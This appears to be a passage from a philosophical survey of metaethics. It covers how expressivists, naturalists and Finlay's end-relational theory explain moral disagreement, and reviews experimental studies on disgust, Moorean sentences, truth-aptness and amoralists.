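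Expressivists can say that people on the two planets use "wrong" to express the same kind of attitude, and that these attitudes clash. Streumer replies that naturalists can copy the expressivist account of claims about error. When someone says that Fred or Susan must be mistaken, a quasi-realist may say that the speaker is expressing disapproval of two people responding in opposite ways to the same facts. A naturalist can say that the speaker is ascribing a property that lying has if and only if the speaker disapproves of such opposite responses. Anyone who disapproves of them can then truly say that Fred or Susan is mistaken.

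Streumer claims only that this works if the quasi-realist version works. That conditional claim makes it harder for quasi-realists to use Moral Twin Earth against naturalism. But a person who says that one of two people must be mistaken seems to be talking about those two people, not about her own dislike of their difference. If this is a fair objection to naturalism, quasi-realists have to show why it doesn't apply equally to their own view.

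### Two Gun Roulette

Finlay accepts that people who disagree about what someone ought to do often assert compatible propositions, but he denies that this prevents them from disagreeing. On his end-relational theory, "ought" is about what makes an end most likely. That depends on the information one has, so people who disagree can make compatible claims even when they have the same end.

Finlay's example is a game he calls Two Gun Roulette. Angie's kidnapper, Sadie, makes her choose one of two six-chambered revolvers, aim it at her own head and pull the trigger once. Angie knows that the left-hand gun, L, holds one round and the right-hand gun, R, holds three. She concludes, "I ought to use L, not R." Another captive, Bertie, knows that five earlier captives chose L and survived, and that nobody has spun the cylinder since Sadie loaded it, so the round must be in the one remaining chamber.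 He has time only to whisper, "You ought to use R, not L."

| Whose information | Chance of surviving with L | Chance of surviving with R | What Angie ought to do in order to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angie's | 5 in 6 (83%) | 3 in 6 (50%) | Use L |
| Bertie's | None | 3 in 6 (50%) | Use R |
| Debbie's (she doesn't know how many rounds either gun holds) | The same as with R | The same as with L | Neither rather than the other |

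Angie's claim is true on her information and Bertie's is true on his, so they don't contradict each other. Bertie can even accept that L gives Angie the better chance on what she knows, but he obviously disagrees with her.

Angie's conclusion is perfectly reasonable, which counts against the objection that she and Bertie are both talking about what she ought to do given *all* the facts. If they were, her claim would be true only if L's next chamber is empty and R's is loaded. On her information the chance of that is 5/6 × 1/2, or about 42%, so she would be asserting something more likely false than true. Finlay makes a similar argument about Bertie, who knows that R, too, may well kill Angie.

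Angie is more plausibly talking about all the information that anyone could give her. Bertie's whisper would then contradict her. But Finlay notes that someone eavesdropping from far away, with no way to reach her, could also disagree with her.

His own explanation starts from what the speakers want.

1. Angie is deliberating because she wants to survive. She has no special interest in which propositions are true on her evidence.
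2. When someone who wants an end says which act would best promote it, on the fullest information available, she shows that she prefers that act. So Angie shows that she prefers to use L.
3. Bertie is trying to help her, so he speaks with her end in view and uses his better information. He shows that he prefers her to use R.
4. She can't use R and not L, and also L and not R. The two preferences conflict although the two statements do not.

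This is disagreement in attitude, but listeners infer the attitudes from the situation, not from the meaning of "ought". Debbie does not disagree with Angie because she also wants Angie to live. Angie knows more than Debbie, so it would not help for Debbie to announce that neither gun is better. Debbie would naturally say that she doesn't know which one Angie ought to use.

### Gloating and hindsight

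People can also disagree about what someone ought to have done when they are glad she didn't do it. Suppose Angie uses L and the bullet injures her. Sadie gloats as the police drag her away, "You were wrong. You ought to have used R." Sadie doesn't prefer that Angie had used R, because she wanted Angie to be harmed.

Finlay suggests that Sadie shows a *hypothetical* preference. Given the information she has, she would have preferred Angie to use R if she had wanted Angie to survive. Roughly, one person disagrees with another about how to achieve an end if their hypothetical preferences conflict and the first person's information is at least as good as the second's.

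The clause about information explains why it sounds odd to say that Angie disagrees with Bertie, even though he disagrees with her. She would give up her preference for L as soon as she learned what he knows, but he would not give up his for hers. If their disagreement were a contradiction between two statements, each ought to disagree with the other.

The account also explains why Connie, a detective who visits Angie in hospital, can tell her, "You were right. You ought to have used L," meaning that L was the sensible choice given what Angie knew. Connie can instead say, "It turns out you were mistaken. You ought to have used R." In the first case she shares Angie's belief about the odds, and in the second her hypothetical preference conflicts with Angie's.

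Everyone would prefer almost anything under some condition, so an account based on hypothetical preferences threatens to make everybody disagree with everybody. Finlay answers that the relevant preferences rest on beliefs that the speakers actually have and express. This limits the number of disagreements, but it adds another clause to an account that already has several, and some critics have found such accounts needlessly complicated. A non-naturalist can say more simply that people disagree when they have inconsistent beliefs. But this simpler account still has to explain the disagreement between Angie and Bertie, who both seem to be talking about chances and who both have the chances right.

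### Does Finlay explain disagreement in attitude better than expressivists do?

Dora and Frank have no end in common. When Dora says that Frank ought to stop, she means that stopping would best protect the neighbour's house. When Frank says that he ought to go on, he means that going on would best serve his revenge. Both claims are true, but because each speaker wants the end they have in mind, Dora also shows that she prefers Frank to stop, and Frank shows that he prefers to go on. Finlay therefore explains their disagreement much as Stevenson would, as a conflict of preferences.

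Finlay also claims that his theory explains disagreement in attitude better than expressivism does. Part of his argument is that Gibbard's view ties each plan to what the planner knows. Angie plans to use L if she is in her situation knowing what she knows, and Bertie plans to use R if he is in her situation knowing what *he* knows. A sensible person would have both plans, so they don't conflict. Finlay reports that Gibbard accepts this result and thinks the impression of disagreement is a mistake. Most people will find that hard to believe, since Bertie has just whispered, "No, use the other one."

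The other part is about the word "not". Debbie has no preference between the guns because she has no idea which is better. A second detective, Freddie, concludes that both guns would have killed Angie, and he says, "It was not the case that Angie ought to have used L." He doesn't prefer that she had used L either, but he disagrees with her and Debbie does not. An expressivist needs a further attitude to tell Freddie and Debbie apart, which is the problem Nicholas Unwin raised. Finlay can say that Freddie's lack of preference rests on a belief about the chances, and that Debbie's comes from having no such belief.

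These are real advantages, but they depend on beliefs about what promotes an end, so they help most when the speakers share an end. The only conflict between Dora and Frank is one of preferences, and the theory still has to explain why such a conflict is a disagreement, as Dreier asked. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley count Finlay among Stevenson's followers for this reason. Finlay can reply that the chess players who merely want to win have not said that anybody *ought* to do anything. But if one says "I ought to win" and the other says "No, I ought to", they show conflicting preferences, and it is still not obvious that they disagree about anything beyond who will win.

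The case of Jack and Judy is also a problem for Finlay. He can easily explain how Jack judges that Sally ought to castle without wanting her to, since Jack is speaking of Sally's end and not his own. But if Judy is speaking of a different end, such as being kind to one's opponent, their beliefs are compatible. Jack also shows no preference for castling, so they seem to have nothing left to disagree about. Finlay could say that they are both thinking of the same end, such as behaving as a good player should. That restores an ordinary contradiction, but only by supplying whatever end is needed to get the right answer.

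### Arguing about how to use a word

People can argue about how to use a word without saying so. If two people have measured the same man's hair and still argue about whether he is bald, they are arguing about how to use "bald". Philosophers call such disputes metalinguistic. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggested in 2013 that many moral disputes are similar. People who mean different things by "ought" may each be pressing for their own way of using it. Such disputes can matter, because a community's use of a word like "ought" affects what people do.

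Finlay (2017), in *Disagreement Lost and Found*, compares the metalinguistic view with his own. On both views, Ruth and Omar may assert compatible propositions and still express conflicting attitudes. On Finlay's view these attitudes are about the act itself, while on the metalinguistic view they are about how to talk. He accepts that moral arguments often involve disputes about words, but doubts that this is the disagreement philosophers have been trying to explain.

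One of his reasons is that people in different conversations can disagree. He imagines Jeremy (Bentham) telling John that one ought not to tell the truth to axe-wielding maniacs, while Immanuel (Kant) tells Gottfried that one ought to. Jeremy and Immanuel disagree about what to do when a maniac asks a question, but neither needs a view about how the other should talk to his friend. Jeremy might even want Immanuel to keep recommending honesty to Gottfried, if Gottfried perversely does the opposite of what he thinks he ought to do.

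People who share a moral view can also have different attitudes to the way someone talks. Two people may both oppose a politician's racist demands for deportation, but one hopes that he keeps talking that way, because it will lose him votes, and the other hopes that he stops, because it stirs up hatred. They disagree about how he should talk, but not about whether the government ought to deport anyone.

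Finlay adds a problem about *agreement* that had attracted little notice. Suppose Ruth thinks the cashier ought not to have taken the money because it damaged trust, and a customer thinks so because it broke a commandment. They agree about what the cashier ought to have done, but they would not if moral agreement were agreement about which standard should govern the word "ought". Finlay can explain their agreement by saying that they are both against what the cashier did.

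Defenders of the metalinguistic view may answer that they only want to explain face-to-face arguments. Finlay replies that they have then changed the subject, since people who have never met can disagree too. Defenders may also answer that a way of using "ought" is just a moral standard, which people can favour outside any conversation. Finlay thinks this gives up what was distinctive about the view, because a person who favours a standard will usually favour the acts it calls for, and then the conflict is about the acts.

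### "That's false"

In a moral disagreement, if one person says "Elmer ought to receive the inheritance", another can answer "That's false." But if two people are choosing a restaurant and one says "I like Mexican", the other can't answer "That's false, I like Thai." This difference is puzzling if moral disagreement is merely a clash of preferences.

In 2010, Finlay and Gunnar Björnsson tried to explain disagreement by suggesting that someone who answers a sentence with "That's false" is rejecting what it would mean relative to their own end. McKenna (2014), in *Disagreeing about 'Ought'*, argued that they could explain how advice works but not how "ought" behaves in reports of disagreement. Finlay himself came to think the suggestion inadequate, because it would also allow someone to answer "I prefer that we have Mexican for dinner" with "That's false", meaning "I don't prefer it."

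He now thinks that speakers mostly don't notice that "ought" is relative to an end. They see that they disagree and that they are making statements, so they assume they are disagreeing about a single statement. Nobody makes that mistake about "I". It is also often hard to tell whether two people have different ends or only different beliefs about what serves a shared end.

This explanation implies that ordinary speakers hold a mistaken view, so it matters how firmly they hold it. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* (2016), the philosopher Justin Khoo and the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people separately whether two speakers disagreed and whether one of them had to be wrong. As Finlay summarises this work and an earlier study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011), people recognised some moral conflicts as real disagreements, in which it was appropriate to reply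 "No", while allowing that perhaps neither side was incorrect, especially when the speakers came from different cultures. Khoo and Knobe concluded that a theory has a problem if it implies that people who disagree morally *always* make incompatible claims.

These findings count against Moore's premise, at least as a claim about every moral disagreement. They don't favour emotivism over a goal-based account, since both Stevenson and Finlay can accept them. They also don't show that moral claims are relative to anything. The reluctance to call one side wrong was statistically significant but far from universal, and a person may be reluctant out of modesty about other cultures. Finlay suggests that people differ in how aware they are that "ought" is relative. That would explain the mixed answers, but it would also make his theory compatible with almost any mixture. His informal poll at a metaethics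 workshop in 2016 suggested that fewer than 5% of those who responded had any sympathy with the idea that different speakers say different things with the same moral sentence.

### Rival concepts

The disputants on Moral Twin Earth seem to share the question of which acts are wrong. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) asks what happens if they don't. Suppose another community has a concept, *ought\**, that guides its members' actions as "ought" guides ours but applies to different acts. We know that we ought to do one thing, they know equally well that we ought\* to do another, and neither community is mistaken about the facts.

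If we say that people *ought* to use our concept, the other community can reply that people *ought\** to use theirs. The same happens if we say that there are good reasons to prefer our concept, since they can say that there are good reasons\* to prefer their own. Eklund thinks that any word we might use to ask which concept people ought to use will have a rival of the same sort, so it may be impossible even to state the question.

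This is a problem for people who think that reality itself favours some acts over others. A goal theorist like Finlay need not think so, and may say only that some acts serve one end and some another. Several philosophers have suggested that expressivism offers a way out. Suppose "ought" and "ought\*" both express approval. An expressivist who uses "true" in its modest sense might argue that she will call "They ought\* to do it" true exactly when she approves of the act, which is also when she thinks they ought to do it. The two concepts then seem to coincide.

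Eklund replies that this reflects only the fact that the speaker expresses the same approval with both words. It doesn't show that reality favours what she approves of, and the other community can use the same argument to reach the opposite verdicts. He thinks other expressivist replies either fail or are equally available to people who reject expressivism.

He also describes, without endorsing it, a smaller role for expressivism, defended by Justin Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg. Someone may know everything about what she ought to do and what she ought\* to do, and still have to settle *what to do*. On this view, "ought" can be an ordinary descriptive word, as goal theorists think, but the last practical question may be settled only by a decision, not by a further fact. Finlay says something similar about King Cepheus's choice between his daughter and his kingdom.

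### What each side still owes

Both theories face a hard test in the case of an abolitionist and a slave-owner who agree about everything slavery does to people. Expressivists can readily say that the two have opposed attitudes. They still have to explain why this opposition is a disagreement when a chess player's opposition to her rival is not, and their explanation can't depend on a shared project that the slave-owner would refuse to join. It also has to cover judgements like Jack's, which go against what the person making them wants.

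Goal theorists who choose a single end for all moral talk can say that one of the two disputants is wrong about whether slavery serves it. They then have to show that the slave-owner, who may reject that end entirely, was still talking about it. Those who let the end vary between speakers don't have to show this, but they have to explain the deepest disagreements as clashes of preference, as Stevenson did. They must then give the same explanation that Dreier asks of expressivists, and they also need evidence, apart from the moral verdicts themselves, of which end each speaker has in mind.

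## What experiments show about moral language and emotion

Emotivists and goal theorists both make claims about how English speakers use words like "wrong", and researchers have tested some of these claims on people with no stake in the dispute. Some experiments test whether feelings cause moral judgements, while others test whether moral sentences express feelings.

Feelings could cause moral judgements even if moral sentences don't express those feelings. If a man hears a noise at night and says "There's a burglar downstairs", fear may have made him say it, but his sentence is about a burglar and is true or false. Likewise, if anger made Ruth say that taking the money was wrong, she may have been expressing her anger or stating, perhaps rashly, that it had damaged trust. Better evidence about moral language comes from which combinations of sentences people find odd, and from whether they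 think someone who doesn't care can still judge an act wrong.

### Disgust and harsher verdicts

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that intuitions and emotions directly cause moral judgements, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards to justify them. Many experimenters have tested this idea with disgust. People usually get angry because they already think someone has done wrong, but they can feel disgust without thinking so, for example at a bad smell. Experimenters can therefore disgust some participants with something unrelated to a misdeed and see whether they judge the misdeed more harshly than other participants do.

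Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen disgusted participant would be harsher than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. The effect was strongest in studies that used tastes or smells. Studies that found no effect also seemed less likely to have been published, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to −0.01, effectively zero. Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, also found no direct effect in two large samples with 1,412 participants in total.

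People who are easily disgusted tend to condemn more. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, so sensitivity to disgust statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in moral judgement. But this doesn't show that disgust causes the condemnation. Landy and Goodwin had already pointed out that people who judge harshly may pay more attention to others' poor hygiene and so feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism might also contribute to both sensitivity to disgust and harsh judgement.

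These results are only weak evidence against emotivism. An emotivist says that Ruth's verdict expresses her attitude to the taking, which doesn't imply that a bad smell in the shop would change her verdict. The results do weaken one argument for emotivism, that moral judgements are emotions because emotions influence them. That inference was doubtful anyway, and the findings on disgust now provide little evidence that emotions have this influence. Anger or sympathy in response to the act itself may still have a large influence.

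### "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it"

Moore pointed out that it sounds absurd to say "I went to the pictures, but I don't believe I did." The usual explanation is that people who assert something commit themselves to believing it. Many expressivists hold that moral sentences express disapproval in exactly the way that other sentences express belief. If they are right, "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as odd as "Murder is wrong, but I don't believe it is."

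Woods (2014), in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, argued that "wrong" doesn't express disapproval in the way that a statement expresses belief. He found "Murder is wrong, but I don't believe it is wrong" incoherent, but thought that "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" made sense. We wouldn't trust the speaker with our children, he said, but we would know what they meant. Woods also noted that exclamations can produce the same kind of incoherence as statements, as in "Go Red Sox! I don't support the Red Sox." So if "wrong" expressed disapproval in the same way, the second sentence about murder should sound incoherent too. Other philosophers thought that calling an act wrong without disapproving of it was a misuse of language.

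In *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023) showed native English speakers 16 sentences each online and asked whether each one made sense. In each study, half of the sentences were about the speaker ("but I don't disapprove of it") and half were about someone else ("but Bill doesn't disapprove of it"). Sentences about someone else should sound fine, so the difference in responses measures how odd the sentences about the speaker sound. To keep people's horror of murder from driving the results, the researchers also used sentences about volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified act, "what she did".

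| Study | Recruited | Analysed | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | 80 | 49 | "Wrong, but I don't think that it is wrong" and "common, but I don't think that it is common" | Both odd, with no significant difference |
| 1 | 80 | 48 | "Wrong, but I don't think that it is wrong" and "wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" | Both odd, the second less so |
| 2 | 100 | 53 | The same, with "under any circumstance" added | The same pattern, with no significant change from Study 1 |
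| 3 | 60 | 54 | The same, with "that's my opinion" added | The same pattern, but denying disapproval sounded odder than in Study 1 |

In Study 1, participants were split about evenly over whether it made sense for a speaker to call something wrong and deny disapproving of it. In Studies 2 and 3, they mostly said that it did not. The researchers ran Study 2 in case people were hearing "wrong" as "usually wrong", and Study 3 in case they were hearing it as "wrong by society's standards". *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox: A Reply to Woods* (Toppinen 2014) had raised the second possibility against Woods. The result of Study 3 suggests that some people were hearing "wrong" that way. But the phrase "that's my opinion" in Study 3 also draws attention to the speaker's own stance, which might make a denial of disapproval sound odder on any theory.

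The difference between the belief and disapproval sentences may be smaller than Soria-Ruiz and Franzén measured, because of how they excluded participants. In the three main studies, they dropped anyone who accepted more than half of the "I don't think" sentences or rejected more than half of the matching sentences about other people. This was a reasonable attention check, and they had announced it in advance. But it selected people who noticed the oddness of denying a belief, and there was no similar test for disapproval.

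Soria-Ruiz and Franzén also use sentences with "if" to argue against subjectivism. If "wrong" meant "disapproved of by me", a speaker who called murder wrong and denied disapproving of it would contradict herself. Contradictions still sound contradictory after "if", as in "If Jakob had coffee and no one had coffee". But "If murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" describes a possible situation, such as one in which I have never thought about murder.

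### What each theory can make of the result

The finding that denying disapproval sounds odd fits emotivism. But if disapproval were strictly comparable to belief, denying it should have sounded as odd as denying belief. An emotivist can reply that some participants still took "wrong" to report society's view, a use that Ayer set aside. Woods had objected to this kind of reply, because "Broccoli is delicious, but I don't like it" sounds odd even though "delicious" can also report other people's tastes. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén answer that "Around here, eating pork is wrong" is easier to hear as a report of local opinion than "Around here, pork is delicious". Their answer is plausible, but they did not test it.

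The finding helps only those expressivists who think moral judgements express disapproval. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén think it is acceptable to say "Murder is wrong, but I nevertheless plan to do it", which seems to count against theories that explain moral judgements in terms of plans. Gibbard could reply that a moral judgement is a plan for what to do in anyone's situation, and that people sometimes fail to follow their own plans.

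Hybrid theorists, who think that a moral sentence expresses both a belief and an attitude, can easily explain the difference in oddness. If Ruth denies only that she disapproves, Omar can still make sense of what she has said because she hasn't denied the belief, but if she denies that she thinks the taking was wrong, she leaves him nothing to accept. Negation is a problem, though, for hybrid theorists who compare moral words to insults. Calling Miss Jones "not an old maid" may still insult unmarried women, whereas "Murder is not wrong" conveys no disapproval of murder.

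According to Finlay's end-relational theory, listeners infer a speaker's disapproval. Woods favoured an explanation of this kind. Speakers can usually cancel such inferences easily. "Marcin ate some of the cookies" suggests that he left a few, but the speaker can add "in fact he ate all of them". Participants found it harder to accept a speaker who called murder wrong and then denied disapproving of it, which is evidence against the simplest version of Finlay's explanation.

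Finlay could reply that when Ruth names no end, Omar infers the one she has in mind from her disapproval. If she denies disapproving, he has nothing to infer it from. If Finlay is right, the oddness should largely disappear when the speaker names the end, as in "If the staff are to trust one another, he ought not to take the money, but I don't disapprove of his taking it." Soria-Ruiz and Franzén did not test this prediction, because they used only "wrong", which Finlay does not analyse, and did not vary the end.

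### Do people think moral sentences are true or false?

In 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people whether various moral claims were true, false or "an opinion or attitude", and 62% chose the last option. This doesn't clearly support emotivism, because an opinion can be true or false. Someone who says "In my opinion, it will rain" is wrong if it stays dry.

Pölzler and Wright (2020), in *An empirical argument against moral non-cognitivism*, tried to ask the question more carefully. They began with 172 participants and excluded 55 for inattention, rushing or confusion. They taught participants the difference between sentences that can be true or false and sentences that only express feelings, intentions or attitudes, and had them practise on examples such as "My pencil is sharp" and "Yikes!" The participants then classified moral sentences in general and ten particular sentences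 on subjects such as abortion, adultery and the death penalty.

Of the 117 participants left after exclusions, 73% said that moral sentences in general were truth-apt. When asked about particular moral sentences, participants classified them as truth-apt in 76% of their answers. The figures for individual sentences ranged from 62%, for a version of the golden rule, to 86%, for the claim that an equal distribution of wealth is more just than an unequal one. Many participants were inconsistent, since half classified at least one of the particular sentences as not truth-apt but only 7% classified every one that way.

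A modern expressivist can say that these people were using "true" only in its modest sense. Pölzler and Wright reply that only one participant who chose "truth-apt" gave an explanation suggesting this, while 63% of those who chose it wrote that moral sentences express beliefs, state facts or something similar. But the instructions had used these phrases to explain what "truth-apt" meant, so participants may have been repeating them.

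Pölzler and Wright also think their results count against many hybrid theories, which they expect to produce a roughly even split in participants' answers. This is less convincing, because they described sentences that are not truth-apt as *only* expressing feelings, intentions or attitudes. Someone who thought that "wrong" both describes and condemns, as it does on Stevenson's Second Pattern, would have had to choose "truth-apt".

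The study is therefore better evidence against Ayer's original theory than against Stevenson's or Blackburn's. It is not decisive even against Ayer, because people can use a word correctly and still misdescribe what it does. Finlay relies on the same possibility when he says speakers don't notice that "ought" is relative to an end. The study also gives Finlay's theory no special support, because Pölzler and Wright told participants that truth-apt sentences could be about what a person or culture thinks. For the same reason, their results are compatible with Khoo and Knobe's finding that people sometimes call neither side of a moral disagreement incorrect.

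### Can someone judge an act wrong and not care?

Nadia, who agrees that the taking was wrong but feels no reluctance to steal, is a problem for emotivism only if she really judges it wrong. Shaun Nichols tested a similar case in 2002. He told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, and 85% said that John really understands that hurting others is wrong. For *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (2014), Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues put the same question to 93 people online, and only 48% said that he does.

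Björnsson and colleagues also objected to the question, because internalists make a claim about people who *believe* that an act is wrong, and John might understand that his act is wrong without believing it. He might also be slightly reluctant to hurt people, but less reluctant than he is greedy. They therefore described a psychopath called Anna who is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong", but she feels no impulse to take it and no guilt. Of the participants asked whether Anna *understands* that it is wrong not to take the left phone, 76% said yes. In separate groups, 46% said that she *believes* it and 49% that she *herself thinks* so.

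Strandberg and Björklund found more support for the possibility of an amoralist in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* They asked 176 people, nearly all students, whether Anna, who watches a television programme about a famine and is not motivated at all to give money, could still think she is morally required to give some.

| How the researchers described Anna | Said she could think she is morally required to give |
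|---|---|
| No further description | 76% |
| Mentally healthy | 79% |
| Depressed | 79% |
| Apathetic | 60% |
| A psychopath | 42% |

The two studies roughly agree about psychopaths, whom slightly under half of participants in each credited with a moral belief or opinion. The studies seem to conflict because the higher figures come from cases in which Anna is healthy or depressed. Björnsson and colleagues worry that people asked whether something "could" be so may answer no when they find it merely unlikely. That might explain some of the "no" answers, but most participants answered yes.

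People may also say that someone has a moral belief when she is only repeating what others think. In another version of the phone story, Anna calls acts "morally wrong" only because most people in her society do, and 45% still said that she *believes* it is wrong not to take the left phone. But only 20% said that she *herself thinks* it is wrong, compared with 49% in the original story. This suggests that many people credited the psychopath with a moral opinion of her own.

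Someone might lack all feeling, not just motivation. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, suggests treating an artificial system as having its own ethics if it can derive moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them on reflection, whether or not it feels anything. A goal theorist can say that such a system makes moral judgements, because it can work out what serves an end. An emotivist can agree only if disapproval need not be felt, as Ayer came to think in 1949.

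Strandberg and Björklund's results are hard to reconcile with the emotivist view that amoralists are people whose disapproval has been blocked. If participants had reasoned this way, they should have accepted the depressed Anna more readily than the healthy one, but they accepted both equally. The results fit a goal-based account better, since Anna can know what would relieve the famine without wanting to relieve it. But a goal theorist still has to explain why so many people won't attribute a moral opinion to a psychopath. These people may doubt that the psychopath is sincere, or they may think that a moral opinion requires at least some capacity to care.
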